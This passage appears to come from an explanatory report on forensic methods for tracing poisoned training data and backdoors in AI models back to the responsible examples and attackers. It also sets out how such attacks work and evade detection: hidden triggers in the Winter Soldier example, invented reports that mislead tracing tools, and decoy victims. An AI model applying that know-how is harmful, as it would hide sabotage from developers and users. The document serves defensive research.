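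If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, a single wrong answer may be enough to start an investigation. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for tracing such an answer to the training examples that caused it. The method groups examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses unlearning, which removes examples' influence from a trained model, to identify and discard the groups that did not cause the error until only the responsible examples remain.

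Shan and colleagues developed a method that traces a model's wrong answer back to the poisoned training examples that caused it. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found about 97 per cent of the poisoned examples. An older approach, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69 per cent on both measures in one test, partly because poisoned examples work as a group and each has little effect alone. Shan and colleagues wanted few false matches because one could lead to a false accusation. Their method requires the model, all the training data and the exact input that caused the wrong answer.

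The method has not worked well for models that write code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) tested it on a code-completion model trained on 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. It missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. The paper's own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3 per cent. CodeTracer has a language model describe what is unsafe about the bad completion, selects the 500 training files with the most similar code, and asks the language model whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour. The paper reports that CodeTracer remained accurate with 8 million clean files.

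CodeTracer's rate of false matches looks negligible but is not. In one test it wrongly blamed 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05 per cent. Since there were only 20 poisoned files to find, at most

20 ÷ (20 + 40) = 33 per cent

of the files it blamed were poisoned. Some of the others may simply have contained an honest programmer's mistake. That is a useful list for someone cleaning up a dataset, but poor evidence against the person who wrote any one file.

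Other methods examine how each example affects the model instead of comparing text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces effects through the model's internal representations. In a test with 5,000 training examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned, it ranked the poisoned ones almost perfectly. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight powerful graphics processors. It also tested whether its method could connect insecure training code to the harmful answers it later caused on unrelated subjects. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60 per cent of the time for one model and 87 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A high score can therefore direct a search but can't prove that a particular example was responsible.

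When a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, an investigator can start with the few it retrieved. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that detected more than 90 per cent of poisoned cases for nearly every model tested. With settings that produced fewer false alarms, it still detected more than 80 per cent. But *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) found that poisoned documents sometimes cause a model to give a wrong answer that does not match anything the attacker planted, which leaves an investigator less to trace.

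An attacker can also teach a model bad behaviour that never appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned fewer than 0.005 per cent of the tokens to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training text. CodeTracer looks for training files that resemble the bad output, so it would probably fail against such an attack. *Winter Soldier* also proposes a benign use, in which the owner of a dataset plants a secret to prove later that somebody trained on it.

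After tracing an attack to a training example, an investigator still has to find out who planted it. If the developer recorded where each example came from, the investigator may get as far as a website, supplier or account. Federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, makes this easier because the contributions come from known participants. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents a method for finding the malicious participants after a poisoned model is in use. Even then, the attacker may be someone else who took over a participant's machine.

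### Few suspects and visible motives

Attribution can be easier when the attack needed unusual access. Suppose investigators have a clue, such as working hours or a programming habit, that fits the culprit and one in 100 innocent people. If 20 people had access and one of them did it, the clue will wrongly point to

19 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2 people

A clue that wrongly matches 1% of innocent people will point to about 10,000 of a public site's million users, but probably to no innocent person among 20 employees. This gives a company investigating its own staff a large advantage, as ByteDance's quick identification of a suspect illustrates. The advantage disappears if an outsider used a stolen account, because the culprit is then not among the 20.

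The choice of victim can also reveal a motive. If the insurer's chatbot approves every claim that mentions one repair garage, the garage's owner is an obvious person to question. Malware that steals passwords from everyone gives no such lead. But, as with a secret loyalty, a rival might have planted the backdoor to make the owner look guilty. Attackers can also mislead tracing tools. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad completions honestly, but concede that an attacker could invent a report. They suggest having a person review reports first.

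An attacker can also hide the real targets by attacking decoys, but each decoy is another person who might notice the attack. With the illustrative p of one in 100,000, adding 588 decoys to 12 real targets would cut the expected time to discovery from 23 years to 167 days. The attacker could keep the malware silent on the decoys' machines, but a target list inside the malware would then show investigators which victims were the real targets.
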